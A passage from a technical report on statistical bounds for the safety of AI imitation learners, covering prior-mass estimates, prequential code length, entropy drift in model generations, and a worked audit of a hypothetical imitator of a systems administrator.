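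The true negative log volume may be much lower than the estimate. A random direction almost always includes some component along which behaviour changes quickly, so the search stops early and misses the long, flat parts of the region. If the region extended 100 times further in half of the directions than in the other half, a typical sample would understate the log volume by about 2 nats per parameter, or 61 million nats for a network of this size (own calculation). Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often along directions that appear flat in the training algorithm's records. This raised the volume estimates, but nobody knows how far they remain from the true values.

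This bias is conservative for an upper bound on regret. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the prior mass by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so 829 million nats is very likely an overestimate of the negative log prior mass.

Two other limitations matter more here. The required radii are much smaller than 0.01, and rounding errors made the search fail at 0.000001 for an image classifier. For Pythia, the prior mass shrank with the threshold as though every parameter mattered, which adds 10.7 million nats for each halving of the radius (own calculation). The method may partly explain that rate, because the steepest directions stop the search at any threshold.

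The region is also centred on the trained network instead of the human. Suppose a human uses some word 1 percent of the time and the trained network gives it a probability of 0.0001. A neighbour that lowers this to one in ten billion is only 0.0013 nats from the trained network, but its loss on human text is 0.138 nats higher. The two-term bound needs a region defined by loss on human text. If g is the trained network's gap, every candidate whose loss exceeds the network's by at most c is within g + c of the human, and so

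$$R_n\;\le\;-\ln w(\text{candidates with excess loss at most }c)+n(g+c)$$

This derivation is my own. Scherlis and Belrose also define regions of this kind, but they measured the other kind because it is more compact and easier to estimate.

Their other results suggest that prior cost tracks what a network has learned. It rose during training, and it was higher for image classifiers trained to do badly on a hidden set of examples than for ordinary classifiers.

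Feder and colleagues ran a small experiment on the effective number of parameters. They trained a network with 7,154 parameters on 10,000 images, using either real handwritten digits, digits with random labels or random images, and then estimated the eigenvalues of the Fisher information. The eigenvalues fell quickly to small values with real digits but hardly fell with random labels or random images. This supports the idea that a network needs fewer directions to learn a regular task, but calculating k also requires the width of the prior and the amount of data.

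### Measuring the learning cost directly

The bound covers the Bayesian mixture. To apply it to a single network trained by gradient descent, one must show that the network's predictions are close to the mixture's. Feder and colleagues note that Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, samples networks from the posterior, and averaging several such networks approximates the mixture. Scherlis and Belrose argue that sampling this way would take unrealistically long for deep networks, and they think ordinary training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also finds that averaged networks have lower losses, which suggests that a single network may approximate an average poorly.

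Prequential code length avoids the question because it is the cumulative log loss of whatever learner the developer actually uses. In the procedure described in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the initial network predicts the first item, training updates the network on that item, the updated network predicts the second, and so on. Someone with the same initial network and training procedure could decode the data without receiving the parameters.

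Retraining after every item takes too much compute for large networks, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the data into blocks and predicts each block with a network trained on all earlier ones. It interprets the area between the falling loss curve and the curve's final level as the description length of the final network. Instead of that final level, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) subtracts the final network's loss on the same training data, which gives a larger figure if the network has memorised some of the data.

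If L_preq is the code length, L_final the final network's log loss per token on fresh text and h the human's average entropy per token, the learner's cumulative regret is

$$R_n=\big(\mathbb E[L_{\text{preq}}]-nL_{\text{final}}\big)+n\,(L_{\text{final}}-h)$$

In this report's own derivation, the first part is the loss incurred during learning, which a developer can measure. The second part is the gap again, which includes the same unknown entropy.

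Suppose an untrained network loses 10.8 nats per token on the first million tokens. After training on those, it loses 6 per token on the next 9 million, and after training on all 10 million, it loses 4 per token on the next 90 million. The code length is 425 million nats. If the final network loses 3.5 per token, learning accounts for 75 million of those nats (own calculation). Smaller blocks would usually lower this figure, because the network would learn sooner. An error of 0.1 nats per token in h would change the second part by 10 million nats.

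Such a measurement describes one learner on one record. If the developer chose the training settings after looking at later blocks, the code length omits the bits needed to specify those settings.

### Drift in long outputs

A network's own output can show that K is large without any estimate of the entropy. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared how uncertain models were on human text and on text they had generated. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 in long generations, which is a difference of 0.95 nats per step (own calculation).

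They also prove that a small gap allows considerable drift. If the gap is at most ε, and we mix the model with uniform guessing at weight ε to rule out tiny probabilities, the entropy per step of its generations over T steps can differ from its log loss on human text by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right),$$

where M is the number of possible tokens. With M = 50,000, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, that is 4.8 nats per step, even though K is only 0.1 (own calculation).

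*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, in samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the entropy in the models' own text kept rising.

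Larger models drifted almost as much on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the difference between entropy and log loss as model size grew. The exponents for prose were about zero in older model families and −0.13 in newer ones. For code they were about −0.2 and −0.35, respectively. Cao and colleagues calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the drift tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. They attribute the drift to models sometimes producing a rare token they barely saw in training and then continuing badly from it. Ordinary text contains so many rare items that more data always brings new ones. These results don't show how far a model drifts over 100,000 tokens.

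Developers usually suppress unlikely tokens or lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Both methods keep long outputs coherent, as does training a model to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues find that lower temperatures and instruction training reduce entropy but increase log loss on human text. They prove that a correction is possible in principle without increasing log loss, though their procedure is impractical. Anyone who deploys a modified model therefore has to measure that model's gap with its actual sampling settings.

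A candidate can show no drift without being close to the demonstrator. The fair-coin candidate from the first example has an entropy and a log loss of 0.693 nats per step, but it diverges from the demonstrator by 0.193 nats at every step (own calculation).

A more general test is to train a classifier to tell the model's episodes from human ones. If it labels 90 percent of the model's episodes and 10 percent of the human episodes as the model's, the data-processing inequality implies that K is at least 1.76 nats (own calculation). If the classifier fails to tell them apart, that is only weak evidence that K is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

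### An audit of one imitator

Suppose a company wants to imitate a systems administrator who has never wiped a production disk, and has trained a billion-parameter network on recordings of her work. The figures below are invented, except those taken from the measurements above, and the calculations are this report's own.

1. **Unit of a step.** One step is one token that the administrator types. The computer's replies are observations, so they don't count.
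2. **Episode length.** A project contains about a million tokens, of which she types 100,000, so H = 100,000.
3. **Number of episodes.** The company has recorded N = 1,000 projects, or 100 million typed tokens.
4. **Budget.** It will accept a 1 percent chance per project that the imitator wipes a disk. This requires K ≤ 0.01 nats, and therefore a gap of at most 0.0000001 nats per token.
5. **Gap.** With the sampling settings it will use in deployment, the network loses 0.500 nats per token on projects it hasn't seen. Two scaling-law fits put the entropy at 0.48 and 0.40, so K is somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 nats. Since the fits disagree, the company also doubles the network's context. The loss falls to 0.497, so the gap is at least 0.003 and K at least 300, whatever the entropy is.
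6. **Prior cost.** At Pythia's 27 nats per parameter, the prior cost is 27 billion nats, or 27 million per project. This is probably an overestimate. If only 100 parameters mattered and some setting matched the administrator exactly, the smooth-model bound would be 0.78 nats per project, leaving out its constant. That is still 78 times the budget, and meeting it would take about 100,000 projects.
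7. **Verdict.** The imitator fails. With K at 300 nats or more, the limit on the chance of wiping a disk is indistinguishable from 100 percent. The imitator might still be safe, but log loss provides no evidence of it. If the gap were 0.003 at every token, the budget would run out after three typed tokens.
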